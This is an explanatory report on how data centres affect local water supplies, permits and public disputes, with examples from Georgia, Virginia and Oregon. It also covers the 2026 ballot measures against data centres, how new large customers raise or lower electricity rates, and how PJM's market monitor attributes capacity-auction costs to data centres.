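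- A higher price per gallon for very heavy use takes 3 years.

The higher price is the better option only if the customer keeps buying a lot of water. A data centre that evaporates water for only a few weeks a year might pay little under it, and one that improved its cooling would pay even less, even if its peak demand stayed the same. A stand-by charge suits such a customer better because it is based on the capacity the utility has to keep available. Freese and Nichols also suggest requiring developers to commit to a minimum number of years, which would reduce the risk of stranded debt.

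Using reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater, reduces demand on the drinking-water plant. Microsoft cut its use of drinking water in Quincy, Washington, by 97% after building reuse facilities, according to NASUCA. But the reuse plant and its separate pipes must also be large enough for the hottest day. The projects that Han and colleagues reviewed ranged in cost from $6 million per MGD for a recycling plant alone to $46 million for a new reuse facility in San Diego. Reuse also doesn't reduce evaporation. ICPRB warns that if a data centre upstream of Washington, D.C.'s intakes evaporates wastewater that would have returned to the Potomac, less water reaches the city. It suggests siting data centres near reclaimed supplies further downstream.

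Storage works well for short peaks. If the utility could supply only 1 MGD of the 2.2 MGD in the example, the site would need about 17 million gallons of storage for a two-week heatwave and would have to refill it before the next one. Han and colleagues suggest combining tanks with software that moves computing to other regions in hot weather. This would reduce the peak, but it works only for jobs that can run elsewhere.

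Switching to dry cooling on peak days could nearly eliminate a site's peak demand for cooling water, but the 100 MW site described earlier would then draw an extra 13 to 49 MW of electricity in the hottest hour. Han and colleagues argue that water is often the cheaper way to cool a site on those days. They value the water capacity for 100 MW of computing at $12.5 million to $62.5 million and the power plants it could replace at $37 million to $71 million. However, they assume that evaporation avoids 30 MW of generating capacity, a figure that counts the power reserved for a site as twice what it actually uses. At 15 MW, the power plants would cost only $19 million to $35 million, and water would no longer have a clear advantage.

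One proposal is for data centres to use evaporative cooling when the grid is short of power and dry cooling when the water system is under strain. This could save money where electricity and water demand peak on different days or at different hours, for example if solar power is plentiful at midday. On a hot evening when both systems are near their limits, a data centre can relieve one only by adding to the load on the other.

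## Local disputes over water, and the rules on supplying it

Data centres take close to 100% of their water from public utilities, according to Bluefield Research's *U.S. Water Utility Strategies for the Data Center Buildout* (2026). Han and colleagues found that operators rarely cool their sites with water from private wells or rivers, partly because doing so would require environmental reviews and water rights. Local disputes are therefore mostly about how a city or county shares out its own supply and who pays to enlarge it.

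### How a data centre gets its water

A developer that wants public water signs an agreement with the utility on how much it may draw, what it pays and who builds the connecting pipes. The utility holds the permit to take water from the river, reservoir or aquifer. In Georgia, a data centre that is a customer of the utility needs no separate state review of its water use, according to the unsigned Compute Law Blog.

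A data centre that draws its own water often needs its own permit, which opponents can contest. Fortune (2026) reports that conservation groups in South Carolina fought a permit for Google to draw 1.5 million gallons of water a day.

Permit rules can depend heavily on the water source. Privette, Cai and colleagues explain in *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* that the state requires a permit to take more than 10,000 gallons a day from a non-tidal river, but sets the threshold at 2 million gallons for tidal water. For groundwater, it requires permits only in designated areas, mainly in the east, and only for users taking at least 300,000 gallons a month. Elsewhere, a data centre could probably pump without a permit from an aquifer that a town relies on, although it would have to report withdrawals above 10,000 gallons a day.

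State law also affects who gets water in a shortage. In most western states, the holder of the oldest water right takes its full share first. Virginia follows the riparian system common in the east, under which landowners along a river share its water for "reasonable use" and there is no automatic order for cutting supplies. Under either system, a data centre on a city supply normally has no water right of its own, so its supply in a drought depends on the utility's rights, local restrictions and its contract. If the contract guarantees a daily volume and has no drought clause, households may have to cut their use first.

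### Newton County, Georgia

Newton County, east of Atlanta, has a forecast water shortage, a steep rise in water rates and muddy wells near a Meta data centre. The evidence on each is different, though press accounts often treat them as a single problem.

Meta's data centre uses about 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to Tan's 2025 New York Times article, *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*. Nine more companies had recently applied to build data centres in the county, some asking for as much as 6 million gallons a day. "We just don't have the water," said Mike Hopkins, head of the county's water and sewerage authority.

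Hopkins put Meta's share at about 10% of the county's daily water use, which implies a total of about 5 MGD. However, the *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024) by Newton County, the Newton County Water & Sewerage Authority and the City of Covington forecast average demand of 17.4 to 20.6 MGD for 2025. Meta's share of that total is 2 to 3%. Hopkins's figure may cover only his authority's customers, since the county also supplies Covington and much of neighbouring Walton County.

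Citing a report from the previous year, Tan also wrote that the county was on track for a water deficit by 2030. The joint plan, which is probably that report, forecasts a deficit in 2030 only if industrial demand is high. The table compares the plan's forecasts with the county's capacity after the expansion of its main treatment plant, which the county expects to finish in early 2027.

| Forecast | Average demand in 2030 (limit 27 MGD) | Highest-day demand in 2030 (limit 39.5 MGD) | Spare capacity on the highest day | First forecast year with a deficit |
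|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, industry uses no recycled water | 28.9 MGD | 34.9 MGD | 4.6 MGD | 2030 |
| High, industry uses recycled water | 27.6 MGD | 33.2 MGD | 6.3 MGD | 2030 |
| Low, industry uses recycled water | 20.5 MGD | 24.3 MGD | 15.2 MGD | 2045 |

The planners described the high forecasts as worst cases, but they finished the plan before Tan reported the nine applications. One new customer drawing 6 MGD on the hottest day would use about two fifths of the spare capacity in the low forecast. In the high forecasts, it would use nearly all of the spare capacity or exceed it. Hopkins therefore had good reason to worry about the new requests, even though Meta's existing site had not caused a shortage.

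The mayor of Mansfield, a town in the county, told Tan that water rates would rise 33% over two years, compared with a typical 2% a year. The treatment plant expansion costs $125 million, and Hopkins expected upgrades to water recycling to cost more than $250 million. Neither Tan nor the planners calculated how much of the rate increase was due to data centres.

In the plan's high forecast without recycled water, average demand grows by 13.5 MGD between 2025 and 2035. Meta's sites account for about 0.5 MGD of that, a planned Rivian electric-vehicle factory for 3.7 MGD, and "Project Lighthouse", whose owner the planners did not name, for 2.2 MGD. The data-centre industry's share of the growth is about a fifth if Lighthouse is a data centre, but could be less than 4% if it isn't.

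The muddy wells have a different suspected cause, which is construction. Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from Meta's data centre, and their taps began to fail months after construction started in 2018. In 2026 they and three other families sued Meta, alleging that tree clearing, blasting and excavation had sent silt into the aquifer, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026). Meta says that all its water comes from a local utility and that a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' land.

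The public body that manages the industrial park did not study the wells before construction, so it will be hard to establish what changed. The US Environmental Protection Agency says that neither it nor Georgia regulates private drinking-water wells. The case is poor evidence that data-centre cooling dries up wells, because even if the families win, they will have proved damage from construction, and building a large warehouse on the same land might have caused the same damage.

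The county is still attracting data centres. Covington has approved a $100 million agreement with Amazon to build a water treatment and cooling facility for a data centre there, WSB-TV reported. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, says in a fact sheet that it is working with the city to bring reclaimed water to the area.

### Paying for new supplies

Columbus, Ohio, has at least 130 data centres and is raising water rates by 18% and sewer rates by 8% in 2026, according to *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure* (Willson, 2026). A city council member said residents increasingly blame data centres for rising water costs, but the head of the city's water department said the centres still use only a small percentage of the area's drinking water. The utility is also preparing for a large semiconductor factory, population growth and worse droughts.

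Data centres may still have contributed to the increase, because a utility has to build for future demand as well as current use. The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency expects industrial water demand in central Ohio to more than double between 2021 and 2050. Columbus is studying whether large users pay their fair share, and its findings should be more informative about data centres' contribution than the size of the rate increase. Experts told Willson it was unclear how the growth of AI was affecting household water bills nationally.

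In Botetourt County, Virginia, Google plans a campus that would use up to 2 million gallons of water a day, and possibly 8 million later. Google has agreed to pay all the water costs at the site, including any new pipes and pumping stations. But in their agreement, the county and the water utility acknowledge that the project could limit the supply available to other customers and hold back other development. The county has therefore promised up to $300 million for a regional effort to identify new water supplies. Han and colleagues say the larger volume brings that search forward by decades.

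County officials expect tax revenue from the data centre to cover the $300 million. If the campus is smaller than planned or closes early, taxpayers could have to pay part of the cost. Ren told Willson that water infrastructure lasts 50 or 60 years, compared with 15 or 20 for a data centre. Many county residents use private wells, so some of them may help pay for water they will not receive.

A developer in Wisconsin took on more of the cost. It requested 1.2 million gallons a day in a town with less than 2 million to spare, and the resulting upgrades cost it more than $100 million, according to Han and colleagues. Early reports said the water was for cooling, while later ones said it was for fighting fires. Many states have laws requiring large users to pay a proportionate share of such upgrades. The disputed cost in Botetourt is harder to assign to one customer. It is for finding a new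 source, which may eventually serve the whole region.

### Northern Virginia and The Dalles

Virginia's data centres used about 2.1 billion gallons of water in 2023, 86% more than in 2019. Privette and colleagues take this estimate from the state legislature's research commission, which based it on a subset of large utilities, mostly in Northern Virginia. The total was less than 0.5% of the state's water withdrawals, and just over a third of the water the data centres used was reclaimed.

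A few data centres use much of the water. Most used about as much as a large commercial building, or 6.7 million gallons a year, but eleven used more than 50 million gallons each, and one used about 243 million. Loudoun County, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, supplied them with about 899 million gallons of drinking water in 2023.

The following year, Loudoun imposed mandatory restrictions on water use. Privette and colleagues attribute these to a drought that lasted for months and do not claim that data centres caused the shortage. Data centres' water use peaks in summer, which makes such droughts harder to manage. A regional study that Privette and colleagues cite projects that data centres around Washington, DC, will increase their average water consumption from about 4 million gallons a day in 2025 to 22.2 million by 2050, when they will consume 80.5 million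 on the peak day. Those projections are uncertain, partly because operators do not have to report each site's water use.

In The Dalles, Oregon, a city of 16,000 people, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, or nearly 1 million gallons a day. Fortune puts this at roughly a quarter of the city's water, slightly below the 29% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Residents have a strong interest in knowing how much Google uses, even though a share this large doesn't prove there was a shortage. When a local newspaper requested the figure under public-records law, the city sued, at Google's expense, to withhold it as a trade secret.

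### What confidentiality hides

A company has some reason to keep its water use private, since competitors might use the figure to estimate a site's size or efficiency. But residents need it to judge whether their utility has promised too much water.

Confidentiality can begin before a company has bought any land. Some applicants in Newton County used aliases, according to Tan. Operators say they will pay for upgrades and household bills will not rise, but non-disclosure agreements in Georgia can prevent residents from checking these claims, WSB-TV reports. In Virginia, confidentiality rules often prevent utilities from releasing figures for individual sites, and the state's annual water report includes data centres in broader commercial and industrial totals.

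In 2025, Fayette County, Georgia, wrote to QTS, a data-centre company, about water the company had used at its Fayetteville campus without being charged. In 2026, a resident obtained the letter through a public-records request and posted it on Facebook, according to E&E News' *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*.

The county explained in *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) that it had failed to link some meters to its new billing system. The county charged QTS $6.46 per thousand gallons, twice the normal retail rate, and QTS paid. At that rate, 30 million gallons cost about $194,000.

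Some residents feared that the QTS campus was reducing their water pressure. The county denies this and says QTS's monthly use over the previous year was less than 1% of the system's capacity. The county is allowed to produce 22.8 million gallons a day and produces about 17.3 million, so a shortage of treatment capacity is unlikely to explain low pressure, though there could still be a problem in local pipes. The documented failure was in billing and disclosure, and the county corrected the billing before residents learned of the error.

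Planning records can also show how much water a data centre expects to use. Chris Manganiello, water policy director of the environmental group Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, told Tan that developers in Georgia had to disclose expected water use in a regional study if their site was large enough to need rezoning. He said one had asked for 9 million gallons a day (MGD). Project Sail, a data centre proposed in Coweta County, would use up to 9 MGD, according to WABE's *Data centers use a lot of water*. In a presentation to county officials, Manganiello (2026) put the project's consumption at 4 MGD.

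An initial planning filing can be misleading because it records only how much water the developer wanted at that stage. According to a presentation from Georgia Water Planning, developers have scaled back many requests for several million gallons a day. Developers typically request 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day for sites with closed-loop cooling, compared with up to 9 million for sites with evaporative cooling.

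### New rules and drought requests

Georgia's regional review process now requires developers of some large projects to disclose their expected demand for water and power, according to Compute Law Blog, but the reviewers may not be able to check the figures. In its review of a development called Project Arrowhead, the Southern Georgia Regional Commission (2026) wrote that it was "not versed in the calculation methods of daily water usage".

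The commission instead quoted an ordinance that Irwin County adopted in April 2026. The ordinance allows only closed-loop cooling, bans the discharge of untreated cooling water into sewers or the ground, and requires a hydrogeologic study before a data centre can receive a certificate of occupancy. These rules address real concerns, but a "closed-loop" site can still evaporate water outdoors, so a daily limit in gallons would be more reliable unless the ordinance defines the term strictly. The study could also come too late to protect nearby wells, because a building normally receives its certificate after construction, and the families in Newton County say that construction caused the damage.

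Other places have paused or banned new data centres. Fayetteville's city council voted in 2026 to exclude them from every zoning district, and many other cities and counties in Georgia have imposed moratoria or rewritten their zoning codes. In Maine, legislators passed a bill to pause data-centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState (2026). She still accepted that a moratorium would be appropriate given the effects of large data centres in other states.

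Special water prices for data centres have received less attention than electricity tariffs, and Willson writes that efforts to protect consumers have so far concentrated on energy. The double rate that QTS paid in Fayette County applied to construction water, so it isn't a model for pricing cooling water. Columbus's study could lead to a charge based on what large users cost the system.

During a drought, local authorities may have to rely on persuasion. Georgia had declared a Level 1 drought response, the mildest of three levels, when the Middle Ocmulgee Council (2026) met in May. Earlier in the year, the state's entire population had experienced severe to exceptional drought, according to the Office of Senator Warnock's *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers* (2026). Planners in metropolitan Atlanta had published a guide for local governments in January, *Preparing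 for Data Center Growth in Metro Atlanta* (2026). In June they asked developers to heed communities' demands to use less water, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drought-Ravaged Georgia Asks Data Centers to Cut Water Use* (2026). Data centres were one of several demands on the reduced supply.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

Opponents also took the issue to the ballot. Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* that early results in June 2026 pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and sided against data centres in all but one, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

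Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures covered in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and Illinois had seven. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres.

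In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) writes that all the other votes either banned construction or halted planned facilities. That is too broad, because some of the questions in Illinois and one in New Jersey were only advisory. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gained the right to approve or reject projects costing more than $450 million on part of a former industrial site. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that a developer had proposed an 800-megawatt campus there, which residents could still allow.

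Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data-centre development, according to Mahoney. This probably overstates national opposition, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which are more likely where opponents are already organised. Opposition is nevertheless widespread. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before the election, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. An Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll of Georgia voters in April found that nearly 53% of likely Republican primary voters and more than 75% of Democratic ones disapproved of having a data centre in their community.

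Voters had several reasons for opposing data centres, and the results do not show how much water mattered compared with the others. Trapnell lists concerns about water and electricity demand, land, noise, and pressure on local grids and utilities. Betz (2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) emphasises electricity costs and local control. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. An organiser in Texas told Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*) that rural residents resented seeing schools close while data centres received billions in public money.

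## When a new large customer raises or lowers everyone else's rates

Utility bills came up in many of the campaigns against data centres, but a large new customer can raise or lower other people's electricity rates. The effect depends on how much the customer costs to serve and how much of that cost it pays.

### The average-cost condition

Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year at a total cost of $1,000 million, an average of $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh), or 10 cents per kWh. A new data centre then adds 2 TWh a year. If serving it costs $140 million a year, the utility spends $1,140 million on 12 TWh and the average price falls to $95 per MWh. If serving it costs $290 million, the average rises to $107.50.

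The data centre costs $70 per MWh to serve in the cheap case and $145 in the expensive one, and the average moves towards that figure. In symbols, let C be the utility's yearly cost before the data centre arrives, Q its existing sales, A the added cost and q the data centre's use:

> new average price = (C + A) ÷ (Q + q)
>
> the average falls if A ÷ q is below C ÷ Q, and rises if it is above

The added cost of serving a data centre can be well below the utility's average cost because much of a utility's spending is fixed. Existing plants, lines and billing systems cost about the same whether the utility sells 10 TWh or 12. If they have enough spare capacity to serve the data centre, it adds little cost beyond fuel and its own connection, and the fixed costs are spread over more sales.

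If they don't have room, the utility must also pay for new capacity:

> A ÷ q = v + n + (1 + m) × k ÷ (8,760 × L)

Here v is the running cost per MWh, mostly fuel, and n is the cost per MWh of connecting the data centre and reinforcing the network. The last term covers new power plants, where k is the yearly cost of one megawatt of capacity, m is the reserve margin (the spare capacity a utility holds above expected peak demand, often about 15%), 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and L is the data centre's load factor. If the utility already has enough spare plants, the last term is zero.

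Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, derive a similar condition that also counts the fuel a new plant saves by displacing less efficient ones. They put running costs at about 4 cents per kWh and new gas capacity at less than 4 cents, even after recent price rises. Retail prices averaged 10 to 12 cents in 2014 to 2016, their comparison years, so they expect new demand to lower the average price almost everywhere in the United States. Their calculation somewhat favours data centres, because it includes the cost of wires in the retail price but leaves new wires out of the added cost.

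Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) are less confident. They write in *Beyond the Headlines* that the added cost can exceed the average in many places, particularly where utilities have to build. CloudHQ, a data-centre company, funded their work, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

The cost of serving a data centre should be compared with the average customers would have paid without it, which may differ from today's. EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) points out that many utilities are replacing old plants anyway. If replacements would have raised the example utility's average to $110 per MWh, a data centre that costs $105 per MWh to serve would bring the average below that, even though $105 is above the current price.

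### Who gets the saving

Existing customers' bills can rise even when the average price falls. Suppose serving the data centre costs $140 million but it pays only $60 per MWh, or $120 million. The other customers must cover the $20 million shortfall, which brings their total to $1,020 million and raises their price to $102 per MWh, while the average for everyone falls to $95.

If the data centre pays r per MWh, then:

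> other customers' price = (C + A − r × q) ÷ Q

Their price falls only if r is greater than A ÷ q. The old average price no longer matters.

| Data centre pays, per MWh | Others pay if serving it costs $140 million | Others pay if serving it costs $290 million |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $102 | $117 |
| $70 | $100 | $115 |
| $100 | $94 | $109 |
| $145 | $85 | $100 |

A data centre that pays the same $100 as everyone else lowers other customers' rates if it costs less than that to serve, and raises them if it costs more. Even a data centre that is expensive to serve doesn't raise their rates if it pays its full cost.

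A large customer may pay only slightly more than it costs to serve. Bertolacini and colleagues modelled a 100 MW data centre in Virginia, assuming the grid had no spare capacity for it. Over the life of the equipment, the data centre would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, a gain of $37 million for other customers. If costs were 5% higher, that gain would disappear. Under other assumptions about power supply, the results ranged from a gain of $166 million to a loss of $92 million. The model leaves out any effect of the data centre on wholesale prices.

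Households may save less than other customers. In North Dakota, where sales grew quickly, the average price fell 26% from 2019 after inflation, but the residential price fell only 9%, according to *Caught in the Current*, a report by Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group.

### What makes new demand expensive

In the example, the cost can rise in steps from $140 million to $290 million. The lowest figure includes $80 million in running costs and $60 million for the network. At a load factor of 80%, the data centre's peak demand is 285 MW, so it needs 328 MW of power plants, including a 15% reserve. The table assumes that customers pay 12% of a plant's price each year to cover return, depreciation, taxes and upkeep.

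| Change, added to those above it | Added cost a year | Added cost per MWh | New average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plants have room | $140 million | $70 | $95.00 |
| The utility needs new gas plants, at $1,200 per kilowatt (kW) | $187 million | $94 | $98.90 |
| The plants cost $2,500 per kW instead | $238 million | $119 | $103.20 |
| Their fuel costs $10 per MWh more | $258 million | $129 | $104.90 |
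| The utility also needs new transmission lines | $290 million | $145 | $107.50 |

Running out of spare capacity raises the average only if new plants are expensive enough, which in this example means more than about $1,520 per kW. Actual prices have recently passed that level. In regulatory filings, Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues found prices of roughly $1,000 to $1,400 per kW for gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027, and $2,000 to $2,500 for those due in 2030.

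The turning point is higher for a utility whose rates are already high. The average US price was about $149 per MWh in August 2026, and at that price even the case in the last row of the table would lower the average slightly. EPRI therefore expects new demand to help more in expensive systems than in cheap ones. But a large part of that $149 pays for local wires that a data centre hardly uses, and large industrial customers usually pay much less than the average, so other customers' rates could still rise.

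*The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026) estimates that the United States uses only about half of its generating capacity on average. Most of this spare capacity is available at night or in mild weather, and many grids have little to spare on the hottest afternoons. EPRI cites a 2024 projection by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards, that about half of North American jurisdictions could have too little reserve capacity by 2029.

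Utility Dive reported in April 2026 that a utility ordering a large gas turbine would probably wait about five years for it. By July, the manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to reach $600 per kW by the end of 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price. That increase of about $400 per kW is probably less than half of the rise in the price of a whole plant.

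Network equipment has become more expensive too. *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* (Millican, Arent and Sandalow, 2026) cites LBNL figures showing that producer prices have risen since 2019 by 89% for transformers and 152% for wire and cable. General inflation and the replacement of old equipment explain some of the increase. But when data centres bid up the price of turbines or transformers, other utilities pay more, including those with no data centres. The average-cost condition for a single utility does not include that effect.

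**Fuel.** The table counts only the data centre's own fuel. A rise in gas prices also makes power from existing gas plants more expensive, whether or not a data centre arrives. Watten and colleagues estimate that generating power for data centres accounted for about 2% of US gas consumption in 2024, and they think this had little effect on gas prices because exports tied American prices to a much larger world market. That argument is weaker in 2026 because, as they note, the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has pushed American export terminals to their limit, so extra domestic demand affects domestic prices more.

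Rates depend partly on how fast demand grows. Growth of 2 TWh over ten years gives a utility time to plan plants and buy equipment, but the same growth in two years may force it to take whatever is available. Georgia Power forecast that it would need 400 MW of new generation. Three years later, in December 2025, regulators approved 9,985 MW by 2030, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, with data centres responsible for about 80% of the new demand. Customers also pay most for new plants in the early years, before the plants depreciate, so rates can rise at first even if the investment lowers them later.

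Where customers buy power through a market, fast growth in demand can also raise the price of power from existing plants. In the $140 million case, an increase of $6 per MWh on the original 10 TWh would add $60 million. This would raise the data centre's added cost to $100 per MWh and eliminate the saving.

*AI for AI* (2026) models the Texas grid and estimates that the average wholesale price would roughly double within a decade if demand grew at the rate the grid operator projects and nobody built new supply. Such prices would normally lead investors to build, but in the model each new plant lowers the price that an investor's other plants earn, so the incentive to build fades while data centres are still arriving.

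### Demand that fails to arrive

Suppose the utility builds everything in the last row of the table and the data centre never opens. The utility avoids $100 million in running costs but still has to recover $190 million a year for plants and lines. Unless a contract makes the developer pay, other customers' price rises to $119, higher than if the data centre had opened and paid the new average. If it opens at half the planned size, the average is about $112.70. Even in the cheap case, $60 million of unused network equipment would raise the price to $106.

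Bertolacini and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre in Virginia that never opened would cause a loss of $415 million under the utility's older terms and $57 million under a newer tariff. These are worst cases because they assume nobody else uses the capacity. Another customer might well take it in a growing region, but probably not if developers across the region cancelled at the same time.

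Such a wave of cancellations is possible. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues report that estimates based on chip shipments and similar evidence are generally lower than the roughly 90 gigawatts of data-centre demand that grid operators are planning for by 2030. A utility may run short of power if it waits for certainty, but it may not recover its costs if it builds early.

### How far steady or flexible demand helps

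The US grid as a whole has a load factor of about 55%, according to EPRI, while planners usually assume 70 to 90% for data centres. In the example, new plants at $2,500 per kW cost $49 for each MWh the data centre uses. If the data centre's load factor were 55%, they would cost $72 per MWh.

Bertolacini and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a system that adds 5,000 MW of capacity. The cost per MWh falls from $45 to $36 if the new customers' load factor is 90% rather than 25%. A higher load factor does lower the cost per MWh, but the dollar figures mean little because the calculation divides the plants' entire construction cost by a single year's sales.

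A high load factor cannot fully offset the cost of expensive capacity. Even if the data centre ran at full power every hour of the year, its plants would cost $39 per MWh. Running costs and the network add $70, bringing the total to $109, which is still above the original average. The load factor may also be lower than planners assume, since a data centre can take years to fill with servers. If the utility builds for the full 285 MW and the site averages half of that, the plants cost $79 per MWh.

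Flexible demand reduces the capacity the utility has to build. When the grid is short of power, a data centre can postpone some computing, move it to another region or run its own generators and batteries. With plants at $2,500 per kW, the example data centre would have to cut its peak draw by about 39% to bring its added cost to $100 per MWh. In field trials that EPRI helped run, AI data centres cut the power use of groups of servers by 10 to 20% with little disruption. Millican and colleagues report a range of 10 to 40% for a trial in Arizona. A 20% cut would leave the example's average at $101.60, so only a cut at the top of the Arizona range would be enough.

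Those cuts came during short events. Once many customers avoid the same peak, demand stays near its maximum for longer, and each further reduction in capacity requires customers to cut back for more hours. EPRI therefore sees flexibility mainly as a way to manage while new plants are being built, and it is unsure how much interruption developers will accept for a faster connection.

Hledik and colleagues are more optimistic. They modelled a utility whose peak demand grows from 3,000 MW to 4,000 MW, with half of the growth coming from large customers such as data centres. They assumed that new capacity costs 30% more than existing capacity.

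| How the utility serves the new demand | Change in average rate |
|---|---|
| Builds new plants and lines for all of it | +1.4% |
| Combines some construction with flexible demand, batteries and efficiency | −3.4% |
| Needs no new infrastructure (an extreme case) | −11% |

The 3.4% reduction depends heavily on the assumption that half of the new demand from large customers needs no significant new capacity, because those customers use less power at peak times or supply their own power. It also requires 500 MW of batteries, efficiency measures and controllable devices, some of it in other customers' homes and businesses. GridLab and the Utilize Coalition, which promotes better use of the existing grid, commissioned the study.

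The utility may not prefer the option that is cheapest for its customers. In the same model, its yearly earnings rise by 37% if it builds for all the new demand, but by only 23% if it relies partly on flexibility, even with a scheme that lets shareholders keep some of the savings.

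## How the PJM market monitor attributes capacity costs to data centres

In the PJM region, households pay for power plants partly through an auction, whose price depends on how much electricity PJM expects the region to need. A data centre in Virginia can therefore raise bills in New Jersey, even before it opens. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), estimates how much data centres add to the cost of each auction. Its estimates for the last four auctions add up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the $63.6 billion total, according to Utility Dive. The method is simple, but it measures something narrower than that percentage suggests.

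### How the auction sets a price

Each capacity auction secures plants for one delivery year, which runs from June to May. PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead, but it held the latest one, for 2028/29, in July 2026, only 23 months ahead. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility commission, describes the process. The 2026/27 figures below come from PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Results* (2025).

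1. PJM forecasts the highest demand of the delivery year, which was 159,329 MW for 2026/27. A statistical model covers ordinary growth. Utilities report large new customers separately, and most planned data centres enter the forecast that way.
2. PJM turns the forecast into a target. It simulates thousands of years of weather and breakdowns to find the reserve that would limit shortages to one day in ten years. For 2026/27 this was 19.1% above the peak. PJM then counts each plant only for what it is likely to deliver in an emergency, on average about 77% of its rated output. The target came to 146,105 MW of this "accredited" capacity.
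3. PJM draws a demand curve around the target. In the current design, the price stays at its maximum until supply reaches 99% of the target, falls to half the maximum at 101.5% and reaches zero at 106%.
4. Plant owners offer their capacity. As in the energy auction, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price, here set where supply meets the curve.
5. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay this price for their share of the region's demand and pass the cost on to customers.

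The rules require electricity suppliers to buy their share of capacity whatever the price, so Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) calls the demand for capacity "almost entirely inelastic". Supply is nearly as inelastic, because a large power plant takes more than two years to build.

Suppose the capacity target is 135,000 MW and the maximum price is $325 per MW per day. As capacity rises from 99% to 101.5% of the target, a difference of 3,375 MW, the price falls by $162.50. If the supply on offer is fixed, another 1,000 MW of demand raises the price by about $48. Retail electricity suppliers pay the increase on all 135,000 MW, which costs them about $2.4 billion a year. Buying just 1,000 MW at the maximum price would cost $119 million a year, so nearly all the extra money goes to existing plants.

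The same 1,000 MW would hardly matter in a region with plenty of spare plants, as PJM had until recently. In the auction for 2024/25, the price was $28.92 per MW-day and the total cost was $2.2 billion. For 2025/26, the price rose to $269.92 and the cost to $14.7 billion. PJM (2024) calculates that, under the older rules, the capacity on offer above the target fell from about 16,000 MW to 3,200 MW between the two auctions.

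### Running the auction again without data centres

The monitor subtracts data centres' demand from the forecast, recalculates the auction result with everything else unchanged, and attributes the difference in total cost to data centres. The 2026/27 auction cost $16.1 billion and would have cost about $8.9 billion without data centres, a difference of $7.3 billion (figures are rounded).

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Cost due to data centres | Share |
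|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The prices and totals come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The $9.3 billion figure follows from the three-auction total of $23.1 billion in Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026).

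Holding supply fixed is reasonable for a single auction, because plant owners had little time to respond, but it is less realistic over several years. Without data centres, prices might have stayed near $30, and more old plants would probably have closed. Beer and colleagues argue that prices before 2025/26 were too low to signal a need for new plants, and that over 9 gigawatts retired from 2023 to 2025. Prices were likely to rise somewhat anyway, so the monitor's four-auction total probably overstates how much customers would have saved if the region had never attracted data centres.

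The calculation would also give the same result for any other customers with the same demand, so removing several gigawatts of air conditioning would lower the price just as much as removing several gigawatts of servers. The monitor singles out data centres because they account for nearly all of the recent growth. In a June 2025 report quoted by the American Public Power Association, it called market conditions "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers". That reason is defensible, but it depends on a judgement that new customers should be held responsible for a shortage to which every customer's demand contributes.

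### Data centres that do not exist yet

PJM buys capacity for forecast demand, so customers start paying for a planned data centre whether or not it opens on time. In the first three auctions, forecast growth in data centre demand accounted for $21.3 billion of the $47.2 billion total, according to Utility Dive. In the 2027/28 auction, it accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres. These amounts include expansion at existing sites as well as new buildings.

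Existing data centres appear to cost other customers almost nothing because the monitor removes the forecast growth first. That leaves the region with more spare capacity, so removing the existing sites as well changes little. Had the monitor removed the existing sites first, they would probably have accounted for much more of the $6.5 billion.

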